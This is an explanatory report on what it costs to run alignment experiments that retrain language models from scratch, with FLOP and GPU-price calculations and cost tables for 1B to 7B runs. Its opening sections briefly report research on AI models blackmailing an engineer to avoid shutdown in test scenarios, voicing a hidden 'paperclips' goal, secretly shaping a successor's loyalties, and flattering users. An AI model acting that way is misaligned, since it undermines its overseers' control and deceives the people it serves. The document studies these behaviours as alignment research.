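# The compute cost of alignment experiments that require pretraining-scale training runs

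## Pretraining, and why some alignment experiments have to rerun it

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Alignment researchers study whether such models behave as their developers and users intend, and why they sometimes do not. They can do most of this work on a finished model by questioning it, inspecting its internal activity or training it a little further. Some questions, though, are about how a model acquired a behaviour, and for a few of those the only direct test is to train new models from scratch on different text and compare them.

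### From random numbers to an assistant

A neural network is, in practice, a long list of numbers called weights or parameters, each of which sets the strength of one connection between the network's units. A "7B" model has about seven billion of them. They start out random. During training, software feeds text through the network, measures how badly the network predicted that text, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. The features a network uses all come from this process, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains; nobody writes in rules of grammar or chess. Text enters the network as tokens, which are common words or pieces of rarer ones. A trillion tokens of English is very roughly 750 billion words.

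Pretraining is the first stage and takes up most of the text. At each position in a huge body of documents, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next, and training lowers the total:

loss = −Σ log p(token | all the tokens before it)

The pretraining objective is only to predict the next token, and it contains no term for truth or good conduct. Predicting text well still requires a network to learn a great deal. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give the example of a text that starts to work out 347 × 28, which a network can continue correctly only if it has learned to multiply. They also describe a story in which a man must either recommend a former colleague for a job or pursue it himself. To continue that story, the network needs some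 model of what both of them want.

The product of this stage is a base model. It continues documents, which makes it awkward to talk to: a question may lead it to produce five more questions, as on an exam sheet. Turning it into an assistant takes several more stages. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, published all of them, with the data for each, for an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. They pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Midtraining followed, with another 100 billion tokens that the team had selected for mathematics, code and general knowledge, and a further 50 billion (for the 7B model) extended the length of text the model can handle. All of this is still next-token prediction and still yields a base model. Only then came post-training, which had three steps:

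- supervised fine-tuning on example conversations;
- preference training on pairs of answers, one better than the other;
- reinforcement learning, where the model attempts tasks and software rewards good attempts.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models to study how training text about AI affects a model's behaviour. Each model was trained on about 500 billion tokens in pretraining, 50 billion in midtraining and 4 billion in supervised fine-tuning, or roughly 90%, 9% and under 1% of the total.

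Pretraining still accounts for most of the training data, but no longer reliably for most of the compute. Post-training uses little data but can take a lot of compute, partly because in reinforcement learning the model has to generate the attempts it learns from. For the 32B version of Olmo 3, post-training took about 9 of 56 days, including repeated tries at different settings. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, says that 85% of the compute for its Composer 2.5 model went into additional training and reinforcement learning on top of another company's open model. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) notes that some laboratories already use about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. A heavier post-training stage has more opportunity to create a behaviour or overwrite one.

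### Two answers to where a disposition comes from

A disposition is a stable tendency in behaviour, such as flattering users across many topics and phrasings rather than in one odd reply. Alignment researchers worry most about dispositions to deceive people and to resist shutdown. To measure such tendencies, Tice and colleagues used 4,174 short scenarios, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can make it faithful to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the AI's own goals. They define a base model's alignment prior as the mix of aligned and misaligned behaviour it shows when asked to act as an AI assistant. On this definition, a model has dispositions before post-training begins.

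One possible source of a model's traits is its pretraining text. Marks and colleagues argue that a base model learns to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional villains and the AIs of science fiction. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, which keeps traits it already had. As evidence, they started the private reasoning of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 with words about not revealing its secret goal, and the model continued with "making paperclips". This is a stock example from stories about AI takeover, and they find it extremely implausible that anything in post-training rewarded it. They say they do not know how complete their account is.

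Flattery could also come from the later training. If the people who rate answers tend to prefer the ones that agree with them, training on their ratings will reward flattery, whatever the pretraining text contained. The paperclip argument doesn't apply here, because it depends on a behaviour so peculiar that only one source is believable. Flattery could come from the ratings or from the internet text used in pretraining, which is full of it.

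The related superficial alignment hypothesis can seem to support the first answer. It holds that models learn nearly all their knowledge in pretraining and that post-training merely brings it to the surface. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) makes this precise by defining a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it. The information a model holds about the task is then how much shorter that program can be with access to the model. The hypothesis becomes the claim that many hard tasks need only a short program when it has access to a pretrained model.

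But this claim is about skills and does not carry over to dispositions. A one-line instruction can make a polite model rude, so the small amount of information post-training adds is almost no evidence about whether it is the source of a given tendency. The paper avoids calling its models "aligned" to prevent confusion with AI safety.

### Why the finished model cannot settle it

In fictional test scenarios, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) lists three explanations that the team initially considered plausible. The training meant to shape behaviour might have accidentally rewarded this behaviour. Another part of training, such as the part that builds capabilities, might have generalised badly. Or the safety training might have had gaps, so that in an unfamiliar situation the model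 fell back on what pretraining had taught it about how an AI in a dramatic story behaves. Anthropic had the model, the data and the reward signals, which no outsider has, yet its shorter account, *Teaching Claude why*, says that at first "it was not clear where the misaligned behavior was coming from".

Kutasov and colleagues now think the third explanation is largely responsible. They found that further training with better safety data and added stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the misbehaviour, and that reinforcement learning did not bring it back. This is decent but indirect evidence, because new stories could suppress a tendency whatever its origin. A direct test would have required pretraining a second Claude without the science fiction, which the team did not do.

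Without rerunning pretraining, a researcher can check whether the base model already shows the tendency, if the developer has released that model. If it does, post-training did not create the tendency, but the researcher still doesn't know which of several trillion tokens did. If it doesn't, pretraining may still have contributed by leaving the model in a state from which the tendency was easy to learn. Minder and colleagues call training path-dependent because data from early in training can have lasting effects on a model's behaviour.

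Comparing models from different developers is worse still, because they differ in size, data and recipe all at once, often in ways outsiders don't know. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose from one release to the next, concludes that documents about later adaptation cannot replace an account of how the base model was made. Even with a fully open model, it can be hard to tell which training data produced a result. *LECAT* (2026), a study of how models learn categories, had findings on open models that could have come from almost anything in a very mixed training corpus. The study therefore trained a small network from scratch on simple children's stories, with added facts about two invented categories.

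The difficulty is easier to see in symbols. Write a finished model's behaviour as

*y = F(D, o, L, s, P)*

where *D* is the pretraining data, *o* the order in which the model sees it, *L* the objective, *s* the random seed and *P* everything that happens in post-training. A finished model supplies a single value of *y*. To find out what the data contributed, a researcher also needs *F(D′, o, L, s, P)*, with altered data and everything else the same, and the only exact way to compute *F* is to carry out the training. An experiment of this kind is a pretraining ablation, and each separately trained model in it is an arm.

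Keeping everything else the same takes some care. Deleting documents, for instance, also shortens the corpus, and a model that has seen less text may behave differently for that reason alone. Tice and colleagues made up the missing text by repeating documents they had kept. Minder and colleagues went further in their filtered arm, where every batch matched the ordinary run. They left the harmful documents in place but switched off the loss on them, so the model never learned to predict them. Both teams then gave all their main arms identical post-training.

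### The experiments that need a new run

Any argument of *F* other than *P* can change. The data can change by removal or addition.

Removal experiments test whether a model's disposition depends on a certain kind of text by leaving that text out of pretraining. Tice and colleagues built a blocklist to catch general discussion of AI and sinister non-human minds such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and it flagged 9.3% of their pretraining data. The model must never have seen the removed text, so researchers have to pretrain a new one instead of starting from a finished model.

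Researchers can instead add data from the start of pretraining, to test whether they can instill a disposition on purpose. In two further arms, Tice and colleagues mixed in synthetic documents, about 1% of the tokens, in which AI systems either behave well or behave badly under pressure. The resulting models' behaviour shifted in the direction of the documents. Minder and colleagues inserted short first-person reflections on right conduct into about a tenth of all documents. Adding documents to a finished base model takes far less compute, but it tests something different because the model has already formed without them.

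Experiments on order vary when a model sees particular material during pretraining. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens each. The interventions were harmful web pages rewritten with warnings, dialogues in which an assistant refuses, and tags on dangerous text. They were introduced at the beginning, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never, and until then the model saw only safe text. A later start also meant less safety material in total, so timing and quantity changed together. The smaller experiment in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) avoids this by giving both arms the same amount of misaligned data, one at a steady rate and the other in a rising proportion. Both arms are then fine-tuned on aligned examples only.

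Changing the objective means altering the loss formula itself, and here the early example is Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. Their starting point was that a network which imitates the internet also imitates its insults, its leaked personal details and its sloppy code. They had automatic judges score each sentence or line of the training text for one of these faults, and compared five ways of using the score during pretraining with the standard objective:

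- Filtering dropped the documents with low average scores.
- Conditional training kept everything but put a marker for "good" or "bad" in front of each segment, so that a user could later ask for text of the good kind.
- Unlikelihood training pushed the model away from the tokens in low-scoring segments.
- Reward-weighted regression multiplied each segment's contribution by exp(*R*/β), where *R* is the score and β sets how strongly it counts.
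- Advantage-weighted regression did the same after subtracting a learned estimate of the expected score.

The models were tiny, with 124 million parameters trained on 3.32 billion tokens of text. The study was influential because it also compared them with models that had gone through ordinary pretraining and then received the same feedback in fine-tuning. This tested whether it is better to learn good behaviour from the outset or to learn bad behaviour and then unlearn it, and Korbak and colleagues concluded that developers should bring in human preferences from the start. The evidence bears only loosely on dispositions, because they measured undesirable text in the models' output, and a network of that size cannot convincingly play an assistant that weighs up its own shutdown. The later studies tested the same question on larger models with an assistant persona.

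The last kind of experiment changes only the seed, the random starting point of a run. Two models trained on the same data with different seeds will not behave identically, so without repeats it is hard to tell a real effect of the data from luck. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 pretraining runs to an existing public suite, giving ten seeds at each of five model sizes. Alignment studies seldom repeat pretraining on anything like this scale. They sometimes show error bars "over seeds", but these can refer to seeds used after pretraining. In the study by Sam and colleagues, the five seeds vary the random sampling of a model's answers, and the spread disappears when the model answers without random sampling.

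Compute limits which of these experiments get done, because the compute for a run grows with model size and the number of tokens, and every extra arm or seed requires another run. Tice and colleagues trained several smaller models instead of fewer, more capable ones so that they could test more changes to the data, and they did not have enough compute to repeat any run with a second seed.

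## How the cost of one training run is calculated

Anyone who knows a model's size and how much text it will train on can estimate the cost of pretraining it in four steps:

1. FLOP ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens.
2. GPU-seconds = FLOP ÷ (peak speed of the chip × utilisation).
3. GPU-hours = GPU-seconds ÷ 3,600.
4. Cost = GPU-hours × price of a GPU-hour.

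A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication. Most laboratories train their models on chips called GPUs, and utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that training achieves. Most of the error in a cost estimate comes from the values used for utilisation and price.

### Where the 6 comes from

To make a prediction, the software multiplies each weight by an incoming number and adds the product to a running total, which takes two FLOP per weight for each token. Training also requires a backward pass, which runs from the network's output to its input and works out how to change each weight. At every layer, the backward pass calculates how the loss would change if the layer's weights changed, and how it would change if the numbers entering the layer changed. The second result is used to do the same calculations for the layer before. Each of the two calculations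 is a matrix multiplication as large as the one used for prediction and takes another two FLOP per weight, so training takes six FLOP per weight for each token.

Tice and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion pretraining tokens, so each model needed about 6 × 6.9 billion × 500 billion, or 2.1 × 10²², FLOP. The compute is proportional to both the number of parameters and the number of tokens.

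In a mixture-of-experts model, *N* counts only the active parameters, meaning those used for a given token. Such a model splits part of each layer into many alternative blocks, called experts, and a small routing network picks a few of them for each token. The models in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), for example, send every token to four chosen experts and one that all tokens share. The other experts do no multiplication for that token. Pretraining a model that has 300 billion parameters but uses 20 billion per token therefore takes about as much arithmetic as pretraining an ordinary 20-billion-parameter model.

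The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses this rule, 6 × the parameters active per token. Its parameter count includes the output layer but not the input embedding, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers, because the software looks up a row in that table without doing any multiplication.

### What the formula leaves out

The largest omission is usually attention, the operation by which a network draws on earlier tokens when it processes the current one. Its cost depends on how many tokens the network looks back over, and 6*N* contains no term for that. The usual correction, which *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) takes from Google's PaLM model, makes the work per token

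6*N* + 12 × *L* × *H* × *Q* × *T*

where *L* is the number of layers, *H* the number of attention heads, *Q* the size of each head and *T* the length of the text sequence. *H* × *Q* is simply the width of the network. The 12 has the same origin as the 6. Comparing a token with *T* positions takes 2*HQT* FLOP per layer, and collecting information from those positions takes another 2*HQT*. The backward pass then costs twice as much as the forward pass.

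Olmo 3 is a good test because Ettinger and colleagues published the training speed, architecture and GPU utilisation for two model sizes. They used Nvidia H100s, which have a peak of 989.4 trillion FLOP per second in the 16-bit number format used for training. The 7B model ran at 7,700 tokens per second per GPU. Using 6*N* alone, or 42 billion FLOP per token, gives about 323 trillion FLOP per second. That is 33% of peak, compared with the published figure of 43%.

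Attention explains most of the difference. With 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and sequences of 8,192 tokens, it adds 12.9 billion FLOP per token to the 42 billion, an increase of nearly a third, which brings the figure to 43%. That match is closer than it should be, because in three of every four layers Olmo 3's attention covers only 4,096 tokens. Counting those layers correctly lowers the figure to 39%.

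| What the count includes | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| 6*N* only | 33% | 38% |
| 6*N* plus attention, with the shorter window in three of four layers | 39% | 42% |
| 6*N* plus attention over 8,192 tokens in every layer | 43% | 44% |
| Published utilisation | about 43% | about 41% |

No single row reproduces both published numbers, so a published utilisation is probably accurate to within a few percentage points. The standard formula also overstates the compute used by attention, because it counts each token as attending to the whole sequence, when it can attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

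Attention makes up a smaller share of the arithmetic in the 32B model than in small models because the number of weights grows faster with size than the attention term does. In a model with one billion parameters, 16 layers and a width of 2,048, for example, attention over 8,192 tokens would add more than half to the 6*N* count. In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, however, attention made up about 2% of the arithmetic because each token could attend only to earlier tokens in its own document.

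Two other omissions are harder to see from outside. Training software often saves memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them in the backward pass. Most teams don't count this repeated work, so a chip can be doing more arithmetic than the count shows. The formula also covers only next-token training, so it leaves out the compute used to generate a model's attempts during reinforcement learning.

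### How fast the chips really go

No training run reaches a chip's peak speed, because the chips spend part of their time fetching numbers from memory and exchanging results with each other. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study that filtered pretraining data to build safeguards into open models, measured an average of 558 trillion FLOP per second per H100 across its training runs. That is a utilisation of 56% relative to Nvidia's peak of 989 trillion, or 70% relative to 794.5 trillion, a more realistic ceiling for this kind of arithmetic. At the measured speed, a complete run took about 15,632 GPU-hours, or roughly five days on 128 chips.

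That is a fast run. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives 21% of peak on Nvidia's newer B300 chip, which has a peak of 2,250 trillion FLOP per second. These percentages are not strictly comparable. The Beam figure leaves out attention, although this hardly matters because attention is only 2% of the arithmetic. Some published speeds are also best cases. The throughput figures in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* are the highest rate observed for each configuration, which for the largest model was the best step of a nine-step run. The percentage also depends on the number format, because a chip has a higher peak for 8-bit numbers than for 16-bit ones. The same paper divides by the 16-bit peak even for runs that mix the two.

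In a cost estimate, the utilisation figure and the FLOP count have to include the same operations. Counting only 6*ND* for a model like Olmo 3 7B and dividing by the published 43% utilisation makes the estimate about a quarter too low, because the 43% includes attention and 6*ND* does not. For the 32B model, the error is 7%. Where a team has published tokens per second per GPU, it is better to divide the number of tokens by that speed than to count FLOP.

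### Ideal time and real time

The 32B model ran at 1,960 tokens per second per GPU, and its main pretraining phase covered 5.5 trillion tokens. Dividing the token count by the speed gives 2.8 billion GPU-seconds, or about 780,000 H100-hours.

The real schedule was longer. Ettinger and colleagues used 512 GPUs for about 9.5 days and then 1,024 GPUs for another 35:

- 512 × 9.5 × 24 ≈ 117,000 GPU-hours
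- 1,024 × 35 × 24 ≈ 860,000 GPU-hours

That makes 977,000 GPU-hours, 25% more than the ideal. Some of the excess is time lost to crashes and restarts, which the team included in its durations. Some probably has another cause. The published speeds were measured at the end of each phase, and the team sometimes improved its software during a run, so the earlier weeks may have been slower. Averaged over the whole schedule, each GPU processed about 1,560 tokens per second.

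Overhead from restarts is normal. In the Beam run, the slow period after each restart lowered average utilisation from 21% to 18%, which adds about 17% to the training time. That average covers only the steps the machines executed, so any hours in which nothing ran add further time.

The Olmo schedule gives a handy rule of thumb. Measured by plain 6*ND* against the full 45 days or so, an H100 delivered about 30% of its peak, or a little over 10¹⁸ FLOP per hour. So

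H100-hours ≈ 6 × *N* × *D* ÷ 10¹⁸

For the 32B model, the rule gives 1.06 million hours, while the actual figure was 977,000. It will overstate the hours for a run as efficient as those in *Deep Ignorance* and understate them for a team with less experience or an unreliable cluster. For an unfamiliar setup, I would not trust it to be accurate to better than a factor of two.

### The price of a GPU-hour

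The price of the same training run changes from month to month. In 2025, Ettinger and colleagues assumed $2 per H100-hour. For March 2026, SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, listed the H100 at $2.82 per hour on its spot index and $2.00 to $2.70 on demand, although spot capacity is normally cheaper. The firm builds its rental indices from surveys of cloud companies and their customers. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes clusters as hard to rent.

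By the autumn, the hourly price of renting an H100 depended heavily on how it was measured. According to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), an index of completed rentals stood at $2.74 on 16 October, up 4.6% in 30 days. The median advertised price that week was $3.53, from 36 listings by 34 providers. The two figures come from different data and periods, so the gap between them doesn't cleanly measure the discount buyers get. But the transaction index gives more weight to larger rentals, so it is probably the closer guide for a team that wants hundreds of chips for several weeks.

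Newer chips cost much more. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives these "implied" hourly prices for 28 November:

| Chip | Price per GPU-hour | Change in a week |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | $2.95 | +2.1% |
| H200 | $6.88 | +14.7% |
| B200 | $9.52 | +4.7% |
| B300 | $10.85 | −5.7% |

A faster chip needs fewer hours, so the cost of a run depends on the price per unit of arithmetic. At these prices, an hour of the H100 costs about $3 per quadrillion FLOP per second of peak speed, and an hour of the B300 costs about $4.80. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100 and differs mainly in its memory, yet it costs more than twice as much. Buyers evidently pay for things other than 16-bit arithmetic, such as memory and the ability to run very large models. A pretraining ablation at a few billion parameters needs neither, so the H100 is the better buy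 if a team can find enough of them. An estimate should use the speed and price of the same chip.

It is also uncertain whether GPU rental prices will rise or fall. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply of Nvidia hardware. Falling prices for using finished models don't show that rental prices are falling, since *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the two moved in opposite directions during 2026.

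The most useful reference price is $2.74 per H100-hour, the October 2026 transaction figure, and the 2025 price of $2 is a low case. November's $2.95 is more recent, but EconoTimes does not explain how its source derives this implied price, and the 8% difference is smaller than the error in most estimates of GPU-hours. Every 100,000 GPU-hours cost $200,000 in the low case, $274,000 at the reference price and $353,000 at October's median advertised price.

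### What "the cost of a model" includes

Published costs can differ greatly even when they use the same hours and price, because they don't all cover the same things. The narrowest convention covers only the final run. Even that is ambiguous for Olmo 3 32B, whose main pretraining phase works out to 780,000 GPU-hours at the stated speed and 977,000 on the actual schedule.

Ettinger and colleagues chose a broader convention. They object to the usual single dollar figure, such as the $5.576 million for DeepSeek V3, and instead report the time from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished model. That was about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100s, or 1.38 million GPU-hours, which they convert to $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. The same model therefore took either 0.78 or 1.38 million GPU-hours, depending on the convention.

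The larger total includes midtraining, the extension to longer texts, post-training and the evaluations between stages. For supervised fine-tuning alone, the team tried four learning rates at once, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours, or about 37,000 GPU-hours in total. Unstable hardware delayed reinforcement learning by at least a day. The total also covers the whole cluster throughout, including the half that the pretraining run did not use in its first 9.5 days.

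The $2.75 million doesn't include the reinforcement learning done after the first release, when the team continued its best run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, about 113,000 GPU-hours, to make Olmo 3.1 Think. It also leaves out the earlier work of developing the recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer, the many small experiments used to choose the data, salaries, and data preparation. Data preparation can be cheap, though. One round of filtering, which cut 252.6 billion web documents to 38.7 billion, cost about $11,300 on ordinary rented servers.

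Development costs matter less to an alignment researcher who can copy a published recipe. Failed runs matter more, because a run that crashes beyond repair or turns out to have a mistake in its data has to start again. The cost of the experiment should include the lost hours, though few papers report them.

For those who own their GPUs, the hourly cost is the purchase price spread over the hours of useful work, plus electricity, cooling and staff. If an H100 and its share of the server and network cost $40,000 and last four years, the hardware costs $1.43 per useful hour when the chip is busy 80% of the time and $2.85 when it is busy 40% of the time. Ownership is therefore cheap only for those who keep their machines busy. The cost is also ambiguous because an owner who could have rented the chip to someone else for $2.74 an hour gives up that income by running an experiment on it.

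Some researchers pay nothing for computing because governments and companies grant them time on their machines. Ettinger and colleagues thank the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, a US government supercomputing centre, as well as Microsoft Azure and the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US programme that gives researchers access to computing. Their $2.75 million figure is what the GPU-hours would cost at $2 each, which may not be what anyone paid. A team with a grant is limited instead by the number of GPU-hours in its allocation, and often by the wait for enough chips to be free at the same time.

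## What a run costs at 1 billion and 7 billion parameters

Pretraining a model with one to three billion parameters costs roughly $2,000 to $20,000 at the token budgets researchers use for experiments. For a seven-billion-parameter model, the cost ranges from about $55,000 to nearly $600,000, mainly because some teams train on ten times as much text as others.

Some of the best cost figures come from studies of subjects other than alignment. *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains* (Seto, Ablin and colleagues at Apple, 2026) studies when best to split one general model into several specialised copies. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining An Analysis of Learning Dynamics* (Elgaar and Amiri at the University of Massachusetts Lowell, 2026) tests whether it helps to sort the training text by linguistic difficulty. *Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui and colleagues at Tsinghua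 University, 2026) reports an effort to train a 2-billion-parameter model at low cost on RTX 5090s, Nvidia's graphics cards for gaming PCs.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Chip | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elgaar and Amiri | 1B | 300B | A100 | 5,700 | $10,200 |
| Seto and colleagues | 1.3B | about 100B | H100 | 1,000 | $2,740 |
| Minder and colleagues | 1.7B | 100B | GH200 | 790 | $2,160 |
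| Luo and colleagues | 2B | 1.4T | RTX 5090 | 22,514 | $6,890 |
| Seto and colleagues | 2.7B | 100B | H100 | 2,200 | $6,030 |
| Minder and colleagues | 3B | 500B | GH200 | 6,300 | $17,300 |
| Tice and colleagues | 6.9B | 550B | GH200 | 20,000 | $54,800 |
| Ettinger and colleagues (Olmo 3 7B) | 7B | 5.9T | H100 | 213,000 | $583,000 |

The H100 and GH200 rows use the October 2026 transaction price of $2.74 an hour. The H100 price is a reasonable stand-in for the GH200, which combines a CPU with a GPU of the H100's generation, because Minder and colleagues' utilisation figures imply the same peak speed. The A100 row uses $1.79 an hour, which Luo and colleagues found on a public rental platform on 16 August 2026. Their own figure of $6,890 uses about $0.31 an hour, the cost of owning the card. The Olmo 3 hours are calculated from the published training speed.

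### Old chips and gaming cards

The 1B model in the table cost nearly five times as much as the 1.7B one because it was trained on three times as much text and ran on an older chip, the A100. An A100 has a peak of 312 trillion FLOP per second, under a third of an H100's, but rents for about two thirds of the price, so each unit of peak speed costs about twice as much. By the rule of thumb of 10¹⁸ FLOP per H100-hour, the same run would take about 1,800 H100-hours and cost $4,900. Renting older chips for pretraining is a bad deal, though a university that already owns A100s may have no better use for them.

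Shrinking the model also saves less than one would expect. Elgaar and Amiri trained six sizes on the same 300 billion tokens. The smallest model, with 14 million parameters, took 320 A100-hours. The 1B model is about 70 times as large but took only 18 times as many A100-hours. On a plain 6*ND* count, the chips reached about 7% of their peak speed with the smallest model and 28% with the 1B model. Very small models don't achieve the utilisation that the cost formula assumes.

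The RTX 5090s provided the cheapest computation in the table. Luo and colleagues used them to train a 2-billion-parameter model on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took nearly twice the computation of the 3B run and cost well under half as much. On H100s, their run would have cost about $32,000 at the efficiency of the 3B run and $46,000 by the rule of thumb.

Much of the saving depends on circumstances that few other teams share. Nvidia's licence terms keep RTX 5090s off most public rental platforms, so the team estimated an hourly rate by spreading the cost of its hardware and electricity over five years. That comes to about $1,763 a month for a server with eight cards. The last part of the run used twelve of these servers, which cost about $1.3 million over five years at that rate, so the $0.31 figure applies only to someone who can keep the servers in use. The cards also have less memory than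 data-centre chips and slower links between them. To speed up the links, the team modified Nvidia's driver software, a change Nvidia does not support.

Other savings would be available to anyone with recent chips. Doing most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers made training 1.36 times as fast in a test at 1.7 billion parameters, with a very small loss of quality. The team also found that each GPU ran more slowly in larger groups, at a median of 238 trillion FLOP per second in a group of 24 and 192 trillion in a group of 96. The whole run took 17.6 days. A lab with three servers could finish it in about 33 days and use fewer GPU-hours.

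Luo and colleagues count only the active computing time of the final run, which excludes post-training, networking, failed runs and the small test runs that guided the choice of data. The model is still impressive for the money. On the average of 15 benchmarks, it beats Qwen2-1.5B and comes close to Qwen2.5-1.5B, two of Alibaba's small open models.

For an alignment experiment, though, the team's cheaper, $4,370 version is the better one to copy. It took 14,262 GPU-hours and also beats Qwen2-1.5B. It shuffles the text evenly in the last phase, while the $6,890 version puts higher-quality text later and averages six late snapshots of the model. Both of those choices probably change how much a document's position in training matters, which would complicate a study of what particular documents do.

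### Why two 7B models can differ tenfold

Tice and colleagues report that each 6.9B model took about 20,000 GPU-hours, including post-training, and cost $35,000 at $1.75 per GPU-hour. The same compute would cost $54,800 at October's transaction price and $70,600 at that month's median advertised price. On their 256-GPU cluster, 20,000 GPU-hours takes a little over three days.

The figure is consistent with the cost formula. Their GPUs averaged 449 trillion FLOP per second each. At that speed, the 6*ND* FLOP for 550 billion tokens take about 14,000 GPU-hours. Attention, post-training and lost time presumably account for the other 6,000. The *Deep Ignorance* runs, whose settings they largely copied, took 15,632 GPU-hours each.

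Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 7B on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. At the published speed of 7,700 tokens per second per GPU, that takes 213,000 H100-hours, which cost $426,000 at the 2025 price of $2 per hour and $583,000 at $2.74. These estimates are probably too low, because the 32B model took 25% longer than the same calculation predicts. A similar overrun would bring the 7B run to about 266,000 hours, or $730,000 at the higher price. These figures exclude midtraining, the extension to longer texts and post-training.

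The alignment runs averaged about 7,600 tokens per second per GPU over all 20,000 GPU-hours, almost the same as Olmo 3's 7,700. The tenfold difference in GPU-hours therefore comes from the number of training tokens, which was 550 billion for the alignment runs and 5.9 trillion for Olmo 3.

Smaller models show the same pattern. Seto and colleagues needed about 1,000 H100-hours to train a 1.3B model on 100 billion tokens and more than 7,000, or 42 GPUs for a full week, to train one on 720 billion. The 3B model that Minder and colleagues trained for $17,300 has the same shape as Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. Luo and colleagues estimate that training Meta's model costs over $1.5 million and that rerunning SmolLM3-3B, a fully open model from Hugging Face, would cost $719,000. Both estimates depend on their price assumptions, but no plausible GPU price explains why they are more than forty times the cost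 of Minder and colleagues' model, which is the same size.

How much text is enough depends on what the model is for. The usual guide is the Chinchilla scaling law of 2022, which predicts a model's loss from its size and its training text:

loss = *E* + *A* · *N*^(−α) + *B* · *D*^(−β)

*E* is the loss that remains however large the model and its training set become. The other two terms shrink, with diminishing returns, as the number of parameters *N* and the number of tokens *D* grow. *A*, *B*, α and β are constants fitted to experiments. For a fixed amount of compute, *N* × *D* is fixed, and the loss is lowest at around 20 tokens per parameter.

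With *D* = 20*N*, a run takes 120*N*² FLOP. By the rule of thumb, a 1B model takes about 120 H100-hours, or $330, and a 7B model takes about 5,900 H100-hours, or $16,000. These are rough lower limits for an experiment that needs a properly trained model of that size.

Minder and colleagues put their two models at about three and eight times the Chinchilla amount of training data. By the same measure, Tice and colleagues trained on about four times the amount and Ettinger and colleagues on about 42 times. Developers exceed it because the Chinchilla law minimises only the compute used for training. A small model takes little compute to run, so extra training makes sense if many people will use it. An alignment researcher who will run a model on a few thousand test questions has much less reason to train it for that long.

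### What the shorter run gives up

Tice and colleagues tested their finished models on seven standard benchmarks and compared them with other 7B models. The table shows the percentage scores of their baseline model, trained on unaltered data, on five of the benchmarks and its average across all seven. Llama 2, Meta's open model from 2023, was trained on about four times as much text as theirs.

| Test | Baseline, 550B tokens | Llama 2 7B | Olmo 3 7B |
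|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 53 | 45 | 58 |
| Obscure facts (PopQA) | 11 | 18 | 11 |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 35 | 27 | 86 |
| Following exact instructions (IFEval) | 62 | 45 | 83 |
| Working with letters and spelling (CUTE) | 33 | 40 | 59 |
| Average of all seven tests | 49 | 45 | 66 |

The cheap model performs about as well as a commercial laboratory's 7B model from 2023. It scores slightly below Olmo 3 on knowledge and far below it on mathematics. Not all of that gap comes from the shorter run, because Olmo 3 also had midtraining data selected for mathematics and code, followed by reinforcement learning, which Tice and colleagues left out. Spending more on the later stages might therefore improve a 7B model for alignment research more than spending the same money on another five trillion tokens of web text, but heavier post-training would also change the behaviour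 under study.

For research on dispositions, the more serious loss is in the model's capabilities. According to Tice and colleagues, their 6.9B models cannot reason over long contexts, use tools or act as agents. This rules out testing whether a model would sabotage a task or pretend to share its developers' values during training. Tice and colleagues instead measured which of two written options the models chose, and they describe the results as measures of propensity, not capability. The smaller models are even more limited. When Minder and colleagues let theirs answer moral dilemmas freely, the models often hedged or refused, so the team compared the probabilities each model gave to the possible answers.

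A run can also be too small to show an effect that exists. On one test of risky choices, Minder and colleagues found that adding their reflections from the start of pretraining beat adding them at the end by about 4 percentage points at 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, and by 19 points at 3 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens. A team that could afford only the smaller run, which costs $2,160 compared with $17,300 for the larger, might have concluded that timing hardly matters. The comparison is not a clean test of scale, because size and token count changed together and each result comes from a single seed, but it still makes a null result from a very cheap run hard to interpret.

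### When the data costs more than the training

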